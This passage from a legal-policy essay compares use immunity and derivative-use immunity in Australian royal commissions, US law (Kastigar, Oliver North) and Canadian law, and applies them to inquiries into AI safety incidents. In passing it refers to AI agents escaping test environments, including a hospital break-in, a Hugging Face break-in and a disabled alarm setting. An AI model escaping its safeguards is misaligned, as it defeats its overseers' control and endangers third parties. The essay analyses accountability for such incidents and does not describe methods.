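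Commissioners therefore could not safely promise the engineer that their decision against referral would last, because their commission will end and a later custodian may take a different view. The government could give a firmer assurance. Regulations under section 9 may also specify purposes for which custodians and recipients must not use the records, so the government could forbid using an AI inquiry's records to investigate the people who testified, without asking Parliament to amend the Act. This would limit the use of the archived records only. It would not make derived evidence inadmissible, and it would come too late if the commission had already sent the transcript to the police.

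## The case for barring only the direct use of answers

Section 6DD leaves prosecutors free to use derived evidence, and many Australian legislators, regulators and law reformers think it should. In their view, a royal commission exists to find out quickly what went wrong, so it must be able to make everyone answer. It would be unfair to convict witnesses with answers the state forced them to give, so those answers stay out of court. But questioning people about a crime should not make it harder to punish them for it. After the hospital break-in, a commission could hear within weeks why the engineer approved the restart, and police could still look for the colleague's message.

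### What ministers argued in 1916

British ministers stressed this argument during the First World War, when the House of Commons debated a bill to set up commissions on the campaigns in the Dardanelles and Mesopotamia. The bill removed the privilege against self-incrimination but at first offered witnesses something close to transactional immunity in return. A witness who made "a full and true disclosure" would receive a certificate, and any later criminal court or court-martial would have to halt proceedings over the matters the witness had discussed.

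A British minister defended the clause on 27 July 1916: "The first object of the Bill is to get at the truth" (Hansard, 1916). The minister said the commissions could not get all the facts from witnesses who were unable to speak freely. Without the clause, the only person able to prove what had happened might refuse to speak.

Other members thought the certificate gave witnesses too much protection. One imagined an officer who told the commission he had been "blind drunk" and then escaped punishment because he had told the truth. Another feared that a general or a secretary of state could admit a very serious error and never answer for it. But a member who shared some of these doubts pointed out that, with no protection at all, the state could force a man to confess and then use the confession to hang or shoot him. The eventual compromise kept a witness's forced disclosures out of evidence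 but let the authorities prosecute if they had independent evidence.

On 1 August the Solicitor-General, Sir George Cave, replaced the certificate with a bar on using a witness's answers in later criminal proceedings. The bar also covered documents, unless prosecutors could obtain or prove them by other means. According to Hansard (1916), Cave told the House that "any charges made must be proved in some other way" than by the evidence the person had given to the commission.

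Scanlan, the member for Sligo, called this protection "illusory". He said that the franker a witness was, the more they helped prosecutors prepare a case. This was a weakness in the compromise, because evidence that police find by following up a confession is not independent of it. But Scanlan thought it would be absurd to let every witness go free, since the guiltiest would be the keenest to testify, and he proposed letting the commissioners decide who deserved full indemnity.

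Sir William Beale also wanted the commissioners to have that power. He recalled an inquiry into violent attacks in Sheffield in the 1860s, where witnesses who were about to confess had asked for an indemnity for themselves and for the men they would name. Beale doubted that an officer would willingly say anything that cast blame on a comrade. An engineer might feel the same about a colleague. Cave's clause did not protect the comrade, but neither would derivative-use immunity, because both protect only the person who testifies. The House agreed to Cave's version.

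### The witness who did not object

A Canadian case shows what can happen to a witness who lacks even this protection. In *Rex v. Mazerall* (Ontario Reports, 1946), Chief Justice McRuer had to decide whether prosecutors trying Mazerall for conspiracy could use evidence he had given on oath to a royal commission.

Canadian law offered a form of use immunity, but only to witnesses who objected that an answer might incriminate them. Mazerall had testified without a lawyer and had not objected. McRuer admitted the evidence, following an 1873 Privy Council ruling that courts should not ask how much law a witness knew when answering. Before McRuer ruled, the prosecutor asked Mazerall whether he had tried throughout to tell the commission the truth, and Mazerall said he had.

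Mazerall's candour therefore directly helped the prosecution. A lawyer who knew of the case would tell the next client to object to every question. Something like this happened in Australian company investigations, where witnesses also had to claim their immunity. Sofronoff's mid-1990s article *Derivative Use Immunity and the Investigation of Corporate Wrongdoing* quotes a judge who called it a "Gilbertian farce" that witnesses had begun to put the word "privilege" before every answer. Section 6DD avoids both problems because it applies automatically. *Mazerall* is strong evidence for a bar on direct use, although it cannot show whether that bar is enough.

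### Why a court might treat the message differently

Supporters also have to explain why a court should exclude the engineer's answer but admit the message it led to. One of the fullest explanations comes from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. ASIC made two submissions in 2015 to the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), a federal advisory body. The second, *Australian Law Reform Commission Inquiry into Traditional Rights and Freedoms* (2015), relies heavily on Justice La Forest of the Supreme Court of Canada, who considered the question in *Thomson Newspapers* (1990).

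La Forest reasoned that a compelled answer would not exist if the state had not demanded it, whereas derived evidence already exists and investigators might have found it some other way. The colleague's warning, for example, was on the company's server before anyone appointed a commission. It proves the same thing whoever finds it, and a prosecutor can rely on it without making the engineer testify.

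This reasoning is weaker for evidence so well hidden that nobody would have found it without the witness. La Forest accepted that using such evidence is, in practice, much like using the testimony itself. Canadian judges can therefore exclude evidence if investigators could not have obtained it or understood its significance without the compelled answer. In the later case of *R v S (RJ)* (1995), all nine judges of the Canadian court rejected a complete bar on derived evidence, and five supported this narrower protection.

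South Africa's Constitutional Court adopted the Canadian approach. Hong Kong's highest court held that a trial could be fair without immunity for derived evidence if the judge could exclude particular items of it. The United States is the main exception, because the Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that the Constitution requires derivative-use immunity.

Australian judges can also exclude derived evidence that would make a trial unfair. Two High Court judges confirmed this power in *X7 v Australian Crime Commission* (2013), and ASIC argues that it makes a statutory bar unnecessary. The power protects defendants, but it is less useful to a witness deciding how much to say. The engineer's lawyer could not tell the engineer before the hearing how a trial judge might rule years later.

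The Queensland Law Reform Commission gave another reason in 2004, which ASIC quotes in its first submission. It thought derivative-use immunity could give witnesses more protection than they had lost through abrogation of the privilege. If the engineer had kept the privilege and stayed silent, police might have found the message in a routine search and used it. But if the engineer testifies with derivative-use immunity and police find the message afterwards, prosecutors may be unable to use it unless they can prove that the testimony did not help police find it.

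### Sixteen months of stronger immunity

From 1 January 1991 to 13 May 1992, Australian company law gave derivative-use immunity to people whom the Australian Securities Commission (ASC), ASIC's predecessor, compelled to answer questions. Witnesses before and after that period had only use immunity.

Sofronoff writes that the explanatory memorandum said only that the clause extended the privilege, and that nobody mentioned the extension in the parliamentary debates. An earlier regulator had warned in 1989 that the clause would make the new commission's compulsory powers "virtually useless". The parliamentary committee that heard this warning made a recommendation that did not match its conclusion, and the government kept the clause.

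In 1991 the ASC and the federal director of public prosecutions asked another parliamentary committee to recommend removing the immunity. The ASC was investigating two corporate groups, Bond Corporation and Qintex. It said it had not examined their officers because counsel had advised that an examination could ruin a later prosecution. With the slower, indirect methods it was using instead, it said, investigations that might have taken months could take years. The Bond group had included more than 500 companies in some 35 jurisdictions, and an outsider could hardly follow the money through them without an insider's explanation.

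The ASC gave the example of an investigator who asks a shareholder whether they made an agreement with X. If the shareholder says yes and describes it, prosecutors can use neither that answer nor X's evidence against the shareholder. The director of public prosecutions expected disputes over every piece of evidence investigators collected after an examination, with "hearings within hearings" to decide where each piece came from.

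The majority of the committee agreed. It also argued that people who run companies enjoy privileges that Parliament created, such as limited liability, and owe the public an account in return. Three members dissented. They objected that the agencies had produced no empirical evidence and had not tested their fears in court, and they asked why a murder suspect should keep a right that a company officer would lose.

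Parliament removed the immunity with effect from 14 May 1992. ASIC's first 2015 submission quotes the official explanation that prosecutors in a complex case might have to prove that none of thousands of items had come from the protected answers. The minister also told Parliament that witnesses could exploit the immunity by claiming the privilege and making a full confession, so that no evidence would be admissible against them.

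The reform was controversial enough that Parliament required a report on its effects by mid-1997. John Kluver, who ran a government advisory committee on company law, set out the terms in *ASC Investigations and Enforcement* (1992). The report had to cover how the change had helped enforcement and investigations, whether it had unjustifiably prejudiced anyone, and what administrative changes had followed.

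Kluver then wrote the report himself. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission, he found that the change had "greatly assisted" the ASC, mainly because it could examine people sooner and more fully, and that it had not unjustifiably prejudiced the people examined. This supports what the ASC had said in 1991 about holding back from examinations. However, the conclusion is about how often and how early the regulator asked questions, and includes no count of extra convictions and no finding on whether witnesses answered more honestly.

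The power still seems useful without the stronger immunity. ASIC reports that in roughly two years to June 2014 it issued 1,107 notices requiring people to attend examinations, and that courts convicted 51 people of serious offences. Its submissions give no comparable figures for 1991, so it is hard to tell how much of this activity the reform made possible. Jeremy Gans, a law professor, told the ALRC that both the 1991 inquiry and Kluver's review were of poor quality and that regulators had overstated the problem.

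The lesson should also be applied cautiously to royal commissions. The ASC avoided examinations to preserve its own cases for prosecution. A royal commission does not prosecute, so it could question the engineer even if doing so damaged a later trial. It might get its answers just as quickly under derivative-use immunity, but the work of police and prosecutors would be harder.

### Tracing every item of evidence

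In its second submission, ASIC argues that derivative-use immunity could make a prosecution fail even if the evidence did not come from the compelled answers, because the prosecutor could not prove that. Investigators in a long case follow many leads at once, ASIC says, and by the end they may not be able to tell which lead produced which document.

The submission borrows an example from the National Crime Authority. A court orders a drug suspect to list his assets, and he mentions an address that police did not know. Police gather enough evidence for a warrant and find a gun with his fingerprints on it, which turns out to be the weapon in an unsolved murder. They reopen the case and find eyewitnesses and matching DNA. With use immunity, prosecutors lose only his statement about the address. With derivative-use immunity, they also lose the gun, the DNA and the eyewitnesses, and the suspect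 becomes "conviction-proof" for a murder that nobody was thinking of when they questioned him.

The example is extreme, but it shows that a legislature granting derivative-use immunity cannot know what it has given up until the investigation ends. With use immunity, it knows from the start that it is giving up only the transcript. ASIC adds that careful agencies would respond to the uncertainty of derivative-use immunity by using their powers later and less often.

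ASIC has an interest in this argument because it investigates the cases that might collapse. Other regulators already work under derivative-use immunity, the rule ASIC opposes. According to the ALRC, all federal environmental laws that remove the privilege give this immunity, as do several workplace laws. A witness compelled to answer incriminating questions in an ordinary federal court can also get it. These regulators can evidently operate with the stronger immunity, although complex company fraud may be a harder test of it than their usual cases.

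### What the law reformers concluded

In its 2009 report *Making Inquiries*, the ALRC concluded that the existing rule of use immunity in royal commissions "strikes the right balance". It opposed derivative-use immunity mainly because this would shield witnesses from "the proper consequences of their wrongdoing". Royal commissions often deal with serious misconduct, and the ALRC did not want them to obstruct the enforcement of the law.

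ASIC lists this review among six in Australia that preferred use immunity. The others are the 1991 committee, Kluver's review, two more ALRC reports and the Queensland report. Their agreement is impressive, though the reviews were not independent of one another. Kluver reviewed the reform that the 1991 committee had recommended, and one of the other ALRC reports relied on both of those reviews, as well as on submissions from the regulator and prosecutors.

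By 2016 the ALRC was less sure that the question was settled. ALRC (2016) reports that more than 40 federal laws removed the privilege but were inconsistent in what they gave witnesses in exchange. Some gave use immunity, some derivative-use immunity, and tax law neither. The ALRC's earlier reports had also not considered a partial immunity like Canada's. Gans argued that the debate had offered a false choice between the American rule and use immunity alone, because a statute could instead bar only the evidence that investigators would not have found without the compelled answer.

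Recent court decisions were another reason. In *X7*, the High Court held that a crime commission could not question a man about offences with which police had already charged him, because the statute did not clearly allow it. In *Lee v The Queen* (2014), it quashed convictions because prosecutors had received transcripts of the defendants' compelled questioning. The Royal Commissions Act already lets charged witnesses refuse to answer questions about the charge. But a commission may send an uncharged engineer's testimony to prosecutors. If they later charged the engineer, the defence would probably cite *Lee*, and prosecutors could reply that the Act expressly permits the referral.

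ALRC's *Conclusion* therefore called for a further review of whether each law was justified and which immunity should go with it. The review would also cover whether judges' existing powers already amount to a partial immunity, and whether prosecutors should see transcripts at all. The ALRC did not withdraw its support for use immunity in royal commissions, but it accepted that the earlier reviews had left out an option that might suit both sides.

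### Testifying early after an AI incident

These debates concerned soldiers, company officers and drug traffickers, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for senior staff. Suppose a commission can offer derivative-use immunity, and the developer's head of research is the first witness after the hospital break-in. Over three days, the head of research describes every earlier escape, every staff warning and every test that ran with the same fault. Investigators then find messages and witnesses that confirm the account.

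If prosecutors later charged the head of research, they would have to show that each message and witness came from a source independent of the testimony. The more subjects the testimony covered, the more evidence the defence could challenge. A well-advised executive would therefore want to testify early and about as much as possible. The minister warned of this in 1992. An executive could also testify about more than a junior engineer could, because an executive would usually know about far more of the developer's work.

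The protection would not cover the developer or employees who had not testified. But the developer could arrange legal advice for its senior staff and encourage them to testify first, and the people with the most authority over testing might then be the hardest to prosecute.

AI developers' detailed logs would help prosecutors with part of this problem. If police copied the logs on the first day, they could prove that they had them before anyone testified. It would be harder to prove how they knew where to look. Anthropic's three incidents, for example, were in six of more than 141,000 test runs. If a witness told investigators which six to read, the defence could argue that the contents of those runs were derived evidence, even though the police already had a copy.

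Prosecutors would therefore want the commission to wait while they collected and studied the records. After an AI incident, a delay could be dangerous, because the same developer or its competitors might be running similar tests. Use immunity largely removes this conflict. The commission could question the head of research on the first day, and prosecutors would lose only the use of the testimony itself. This is probably the best argument for applying the royal commission model to AI.

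The argument is much weaker against the partial immunity that Gans proposed. Under that rule, prosecutors could still use the colleague's warning if an ordinary search of the company's messages would have found it. A court would exclude it only if investigators would not have found it without the engineer's answer, for instance because the colleague had sent it from a private account that nobody else knew about. An executive could not make the developer's ordinary records unusable in a prosecution by describing them first, although prosecutors and defence lawyers would still have to argue about what a search would have found.

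## The case that evidence derived from answers must be barred too

Critics of use immunity argue that it can leave a witness who is forced to answer worse off than one who stays silent. If the engineer in the hospital case could refuse to answer, police might never find the colleague's warning message. If a royal commission compels the answer, police can go straight to the message, and a jury could convict the engineer on evidence that prosecutors have only because the engineer told the truth.

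Parliament took away witnesses' privilege against self-incrimination and gave them use immunity in return, which on this view is too little. Donaghue (2000), in *Coercive Questioning after Charge*, notes that a witness who can stay silent prevents any derivative use of an answer. Use immunity does not restore that protection.

Barring only the answers themselves also leaves candid witnesses more exposed than evasive ones, as Scanlan complained in 1916. An engineer who claims not to remember any warning gives police no leads, while one who identifies the colleague, the time of the message and the private account it came from gives them several. The second engineer is more likely to be charged, even though a safety inquiry needs the details that engineer gave.

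The usual justifications for the privilege seem to cover derived evidence as well. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission, the privilege protects human dignity and keeps the burden of proof on the prosecution. The commission quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that a defendant's fault was not to be "wrung out of himself" but discovered "by other means and other men". If police question the colleague because the engineer was forced to name them, they have found another witness, but they used the engineer's compelled answer to do so.

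Justice La Forest replied that derived evidence exists whether or not the witness speaks. Critics can accept this and still object that prosecutors did not have the message until they used a method the privilege would have denied them. The US Supreme Court took much the same view in 1892.

### The immunity that fell short in 1892

In *Counselman v. Hitchcock*, a witness refused to testify before a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. He refused even though a federal law first passed in 1868 provided that evidence obtained from a witness in a judicial proceeding could not be "given in evidence, or in any manner used against him" in a federal court. A lower court held him in contempt.

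The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the witness in 1892, for reasons Justice Powell later explained in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). The court had read the immunity law as protecting only the testimony itself, so prosecutors could still use it to "search out other testimony". They might then convict the witness, even though "if he had refused to answer, he could not possibly have been convicted". An immunity narrower than the privilege could not replace it, so the witness had been entitled to stay silent.

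On this reading, the 1868 law did roughly what section 6DD does. In *Sorby*, decided in 1983, the High Court of Australia noticed the same gap. But unlike the Australian Parliament, Congress could not remove the privilege, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects it. Congress therefore had to offer witnesses more protection.

Senator Cullom introduced a bill sixteen days after the decision and argued that without effective immunity nobody could enforce the Interstate Commerce Act. The bill became law in 1893 and gave witnesses transactional immunity, so prosecutors could not charge them over any "transaction, matter or thing" they testified about.

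Transactional immunity remained the usual American form until 1970, when more than fifty federal laws granted immunity. The Justice Department's *Use Immunity, Transactional Immunity, Informal Immunity, Derivative Use*, an archived guide for prosecutors, mentions the Cotton Research and Promotion Act and the Connally Hot Oil Act among them. Congress then replaced these provisions with a single scheme that reduced the protection to use and derivative-use immunity.

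### What prosecutors must prove under *Kastigar*

The main provision of *Immunity of Witnesses*, in title 18 of the U.S. Code, is section 6002. Once a witness receives an immunity order, they can no longer refuse to answer by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination. In exchange, nobody may use the testimony, or any information "directly or indirectly derived" from it, against the witness "in any criminal case". The exceptions are prosecutions for perjury, false statements or otherwise disobeying the order.

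Kastigar and another witness challenged the new law in 1971. The government had summoned them to a grand jury in California. It expected them to claim the privilege, so it obtained immunity orders in advance. But they refused to answer, arguing mainly that only transactional immunity was enough. A judge committed them to custody until they answered or the grand jury's term ended.

The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to two. Powell wrote that the privilege had only ever stopped the state from convicting people through their own forced testimony, not from prosecuting them. An immunity that covered the testimony and everything derived from it therefore left both sides in "substantially the same position" as if the witness had stayed silent. The 1892 court had called for "absolute immunity against future prosecution" in *Counselman*, but the majority held that it had not needed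 to go so far to decide that case.

The witnesses also objected, on practical grounds, that prosecutors might pick up names and leads from the testimony and that a defendant might never be able to show how. The majority answered by placing the burden of proof on the prosecution. Defendants need only show that they testified under immunity about matters related to the charge. The government must then prove that its evidence came from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony".

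Powell also compared compelled testimony with confessions that police obtain by force. Courts exclude such a confession and the evidence derived from it, but still allow a prosecution on other evidence. He saw no reason to give complete amnesty to a witness the state had questioned lawfully when a person the police had abused did not get it.

Justice Douglas, in dissent, thought that anyone the state forces to give incriminating testimony is a witness against themselves, whatever happens to the testimony afterwards. Justice Marshall, also dissenting, made the more practical argument that information moves through an investigating agency in such roundabout ways that even an honest prosecutor may not know where a lead began.

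If the engineer had testified under an American order and prosecutors later brought charges, the judge would hold a *Kastigar* hearing, where the prosecutor would have to account for the source of each piece of evidence.

The rule also bars evidence that investigators find because a person's compelled disclosures led them to focus on that person. If the police had no interest in the engineer until the testimony and then searched the engineer's laptop, a prosecutor could not use what they found, even if the engineer had never mentioned the laptop. This broader protection is a considerable advantage over section 6DD, and it is also why ASIC objects that prosecutors in a long case could not meet the burden.

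### What an Anthropic executive may refuse to answer

Executives at AI developers may soon have to decide whether to claim the American privilege. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the subpoenas requested documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency had begun its investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

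The agency then turned to individuals. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

The companies cannot claim the privilege, but the executives can, even though the FTC's investigation is civil. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Kastigar* that a witness may claim the privilege in any kind of proceeding, including an administrative inquiry.

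An executive might therefore refuse to say what they knew about earlier escapes when they approved a test with reduced safeguards. They would have much weaker grounds for refusing if the FTC asked how the company sets its subscription prices.

The executive would also need a reasonable fear of prosecution, and the 2026 incidents make that hard to assess. Tucker reported in late September that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation, but he also quoted Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that". That might satisfy a judge, even if a conviction is unlikely.

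Refusing to answer could hurt a company commercially. The FTC sent its demands for testimony on the day Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors, who might be alarmed to hear that an executive had declined to discuss safety incidents for fear of self-incrimination. Some executives may prefer to answer, but if they do so without claiming the privilege or obtaining an order, section 6002 does not protect them, and prosecutors could use the answers directly. In an Australian royal commission, section 6DD would have protected the same answers automatically.

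### How a witness gets an immunity order

An FTC demand for testimony does not come with immunity. The FTC can issue an immunity order, but under the U.S. Code's *Certain administrative proceedings* it needs the attorney general's approval. It must also judge that the testimony may be necessary to the public interest, and that the witness has refused to answer on the ground of self-incrimination or is likely to.

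The Justice Department's *Witness Immunity* explains how officials decide on an agency's request for immunity. One division reviews the request, and the Criminal Division must confirm that it has no objection. The department's guidance on grand juries and trials tells prosecutors to consider how valuable the testimony would be, how culpable the witness is compared with others, and whether they could successfully prosecute the witness first. It also states a preference for punishing offenders before compelling them to testify.

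If the case reached a formal FTC hearing, the agency's trial lawyers would ask the attorney general to approve the order, and an administrative law judge could then issue it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders requiring witnesses to testify or provide other information and granting immunity* sets out this procedure.

In practice, this gives prosecutors a veto over the FTC's questions, whereas an Australian commissioner doesn't need their permission. If the Justice Department thought it might charge an Anthropic executive, it would have good reason to refuse immunity, and the FTC would have to do without the executive's answer. The witnesses most at risk of prosecution may also know the most about what went wrong.

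The executive gains a further safeguard after testifying. Federal prosecutors need the attorney general's express written authorisation to charge an immunised witness with an offence that the testimony first disclosed, or one closely related to it. Their request should explain how they will prove that their evidence is independent of the testimony. A senior official therefore has to consider the *Kastigar* problem before prosecutors file charges, when they can still drop the case easily.

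But section 6002 applies only to criminal cases, so it would not stop a plaintiff from using an executive's immunised answers against them in a civil claim. This matters because most of the legal action so far is civil. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. An engineer who feared a lawsuit more than prison would be better off under section 6DD, which covers civil claims too.

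### Oliver North and the televised hearings

The best evidence of the harm the American rule can do comes from the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress wanted a public explanation quickly, so it granted immunity to Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, and questioned him on live television in July 1987. An independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed to act outside the normal chain of command, later charged North, and a jury convicted him on three counts.

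Millions of people, including future prosecution witnesses, had watched the hearings. LexPlug's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, a summary for law students, says that one key witness, Robert McFarlane, changed his account to Congress after hearing North's. McFarlane had been North's superior as national security adviser. The trial judge told witnesses not to repeat anything they had learned from North's testimony, but did not hold a full hearing on whether they could separate it from what they already knew.

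In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated all three of North's convictions because the trial judge had not held that hearing. It told the trial court to examine the content and sources of each witness's evidence, if necessary "line-by-line and item-by-item".

The independent counsel asked the court to reconsider, arguing that if the prosecutors had not been exposed to North's testimony, their evidence must have come from independent sources. The D.C. Circuit called this a "bold proposition" and rejected it. Even if a prosecutor never read the transcript, a witness who had watched the hearing could still bring its contents into court.

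In *United States v. Oliver L. North*, a dissenting judge on the D.C. Circuit complained that the majority demanded too much of prosecutors. They would have to show that the immunised testimony had not motivated their witnesses to come forward, and that they had "canned" the witnesses' evidence, meaning recorded it before the witnesses heard the testimony. The judge thought the recording requirement had no basis in existing law.

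The independent counsel dropped the case in 1991. Later that year, in *United States v. Poindexter*, the D.C. Circuit reversed all five convictions of John Poindexter, another former national security adviser, because the prosecutor had failed to prove that his compelled testimony to Congress played no part in the trial. Gilbert (1993), in *Future of Congressional Use Immunity After United States v. North*, writes that before these rulings people thought the government could still prosecute someone Congress had given immunity.

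Supporters of derivative-use immunity can reasonably answer that North's case was unusual, because Congress chose to put him on television and few regulatory investigations attract such an audience. The same court, the D.C. Circuit, dealt with a more ordinary case in *United States of America v. William J. Kilroy* (1994), where investigators had breached an immunity agreement. The trial judge found that the charges rested entirely on one witness, who had never had access to the information from the breach. Tracing the evidence was fairly easy with a single untainted witness.

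A case about armed security guards was harder and more closely resembles an incident inquiry. After guards shot Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007, State Department investigators took statements from the guards under threat of dismissal, and parts of those statements reached the press. The D.C. Circuit (2011) recounted in *United States v. Slough* that the trial court found exposure to the statements had tainted much of the evidence before the grand jury, including testimony from other guards and Iraqi victims and a journal that one guard had kept. The trial court dismissed the charges, but the appeals court revived the case, and in 2014 a jury convicted four of the guards.

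*Slough* suggests that prosecutors can recover from tainted evidence, though it took them seven years. It also shows how easily colleagues can contaminate one another's evidence. An AI developer's staff would probably follow a public hearing about their incident closely. If the engineer testified on a livestream, the colleague who sent the warning could watch. Under the American rule, a defence lawyer could later ask whether the colleague remembered the message or had learned its importance from the engineer. A commission could reduce the problem by sitting in private, or by letting police record the colleague's account first.

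### Canada's test of what police could have found

Canadian law gives witnesses part of the American protection. In *R v S (RJ)* (1995), prosecutors had charged two young people separately over the same break-in. When they summoned one to testify at the other's trial, he objected that his answers could help them convict him later. The Supreme Court of Canada held that prosecutors could compel him to testify, but that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms would limit how they used the results of his testimony.

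The court barred the use of his testimony to incriminate him. As the ALRC explains, the court also protected him from derived evidence that investigators could not have found, or seen the significance of, without his testimony.

American courts look at where the evidence actually came from, while Canadian courts look at what would have happened if the witness had said nothing. Suppose police found the colleague's warning on the developer's main message server because the engineer told them to look there. An American prosecutor probably couldn't use the warning, because the lead came from the compelled answer. A Canadian prosecutor could use it by showing that police would have searched the server anyway. If the warning was in a private account that nobody else knew about, the engineer would have a good chance of getting it excluded in either country.

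The words about significance could matter a good deal for AI. Police might copy a configuration file on the first day and see nothing unusual in it. Months later, an engineer tells an inquiry that one setting disconnected the alarm that should have stopped the test. Canadian courts could exclude the file, even though police already had it, if police could not have understood its significance without the engineer's answers.

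Later in 1995, in *British Columbia Securities Commission v Branch*, the Canadian court explained that the accused must show a plausible connection between the compelled testimony and the disputed evidence. The prosecution must then show, on the balance of probabilities, that investigators would inevitably have discovered the evidence without the testimony.

This is easier for prosecutors to meet than the American burden, because they can rely on a search they never carried out. It is also less predictable for witnesses, because a detective can usually describe afterwards how an ordinary investigation would have found the message, and a defence lawyer may struggle to prove otherwise.

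| | Australian royal commission (section 6DD) | United States (section 6002) | Canada (*R v S (RJ)* and *Branch*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compelled answer | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Derived evidence | Allowed, unless a judge excludes it as unfair | Barred | Barred only if investigators could not have found or understood it without the answer |
| Burden of proof for derived evidence | On the accused, who must persuade the judge to exclude it | On the prosecution, which must prove an independent source | On the accused to show a plausible link, then on the prosecution to show inevitable discovery |
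| Civil cases against the witness | Covered | Not covered | Generally not covered |
| How the protection begins | Automatically | By an order that needs Justice Department approval | Automatically |

The table covers evidence that the same country's authorities compelled, and testimony compelled abroad raises separate problems.

### Gans's criticism of the Australian statutes

Jeremy Gans proposed to the ALRC a partial immunity that would put something close to the Canadian rule into Australian statutes. His criticism of those statutes is strongest for evidence that only the witness could have revealed, which prosecutors can still use under use immunity alone. La Forest accepted that using such evidence is much like using the testimony itself, so the main argument for use immunity seems to support Gans's exception to it.

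The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, went further in its submission, arguing that a law that removes the privilege without giving derivative-use immunity may be unjustifiable for that reason alone. The National Association of Community Legal Centres, in its submission, was worried about vulnerable people facing the resources of the state. That concern applies more to a junior engineer than to the executives of a company like OpenAI, who can afford good lawyers.

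ASIC also thought the Canadian approach a useful model, but described it as use immunity together with "a flexible judicial discretion" to exclude a narrow category of evidence. On that description, Australian judges already have a similar discretion, whereas Gans wanted the protection written into the statute.

In 2009 Marilyn Warren, then chief justice of Victoria's Supreme Court, considered whether discretion was enough under a state law that let investigators compel answers about organised crime. She accepted that courts have an inherent power to keep trials fair, but found that deciding case by case would not protect the privilege sufficiently. She preferred the Canadian test and, relying on Victoria's human rights charter, read it into the state law as an immunity.

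## The case for protecting the safety investigation instead of the witness

The argument for protecting the investigation is that an immunity covering only witnesses protects the wrong party. Derivative-use immunity would make it safer for the engineer to describe the colleague's warning, but it would not help the developer, which controls much of what an inquiry can learn. The developer owns the servers that hold the logs and messages, and it decides whether to search old tests for other escapes and whether to tell anybody about the ones it finds.

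Lawmakers in transport and cyber security have mostly taken a different approach, restricting what people can do with information once a safety body has it. The protection can therefore cover a company as well as its staff. These laws were not written for AI developers, so the comparisons below are analogies.

### What a company has to fear

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought that claims for compensation over the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 might be conceptually simpler than criminal charges. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a claimant would have to sue the people or organisations around it under ordinary principles of duty, breach and causation. The firm expected any dispute or regulatory investigation to centre on the record of which safeguards were in place and why.

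A safety investigator would want to read the same record. Cohen and colleagues advised companies to keep one as a defence against a claim of recklessness. That is good advice for a company that took care, but a careless one has a reason to write little down and volunteer even less. Section 6DD does not remove that reason, because it protects only natural persons. Even if Parliament extended it to companies, it would only keep evidence out of court, and a customer who read the transcript could still cancel a contract.

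### *Caltex* and *Braswell*

A company cannot refuse to hand over documents on the ground that they would incriminate it. The leading Australian case began in 1990, when a New South Wales pollution regulator charged the oil refiner Caltex. Caltex received two notices to produce documents, one under the state's Clean Waters Act and one under the rules of the court hearing the charges. It claimed the privilege against self-incrimination against both.

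Stone (1994) explains that four of the seven High Court judges in *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex Refining Co Pty Ltd* held that companies do not have the privilege against self-incrimination. Three of the four reasoned that a company has no human dignity to protect and usually has more resources than a person when facing the state. They took more seriously the argument that prosecutors should prove a case without the accused's help. But prosecutors would still have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and they could seldom detect corporate crime without the company's own documents. Justice McHugh added that a company does not create evidence against itself by producing documents that already exist, an argument that resembles La Forest's reasoning about derived evidence.

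The three dissenting judges accepted that corporate crime was hard to investigate. They thought Parliament should deal with this by removing the privilege in particular statutes, as it had often done.

*Caltex* left some doubt about whether a company can refuse to produce documents to a court. Justice Brennan, the fourth judge in the majority, thought a company could still resist a court's demand for documents that would expose it to a penalty. He and the three dissenters would all have let Caltex refuse the court's notice, though for incompatible reasons. The doubt matters little to a royal commission, because Brennan's exception applied only to the courts' own procedures, and he let the regulator's statutory notice stand. The Australian Law Reform Commission notes that the uniform evidence legislation also abolished the privilege for companies, although a director can still claim it against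 personal liability.

American companies have lacked the privilege against self-incrimination since *Hale v. Henkel* in 1906. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury demanded the books of two companies from Randy Braswell, who was president of both and ultimately owned them. He argued that the act of handing over the books would incriminate him personally. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he held the books for the companies and had to produce them, but that prosecutors could not use the fact that he personally had produced them as evidence against him.

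If the colleague's warning is on the developer's message server, an investigator with the right powers can therefore demand it in either country, and the engineer cannot object, even if they run the server. However, US appeals courts disagree about whether this rule covers former employees, according to *Former Corporate Employees and the Collective Entity Doctrine* (2025). An engineer who resigned with work messages on a personal phone might be able to withhold them in one part of the United States but not in another.

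### What an investigator does not know to demand

Companies may still need protection despite these rulings, because a demand is useful only to an investigator who knows that something happened and roughly what to ask for. For example, a commission that had never heard of Anthropic's three incidents could not have demanded the few test runs that mattered. A company can also fully comply with a demand for a configuration file without mentioning that one of the file's settings disconnected an alarm.

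Supporters of protected investigations want companies to come forward before anyone asks, and to explain what their records mean. Anthropic published its findings without this protection, so a company does not always need it. The argument for protection is stronger for a developer whose records look worse than Anthropic's, or whose incident has no victim who is likely to notice. Whether protection would persuade that developer to speak is an empirical question.

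### How Australian transport law protects an interview

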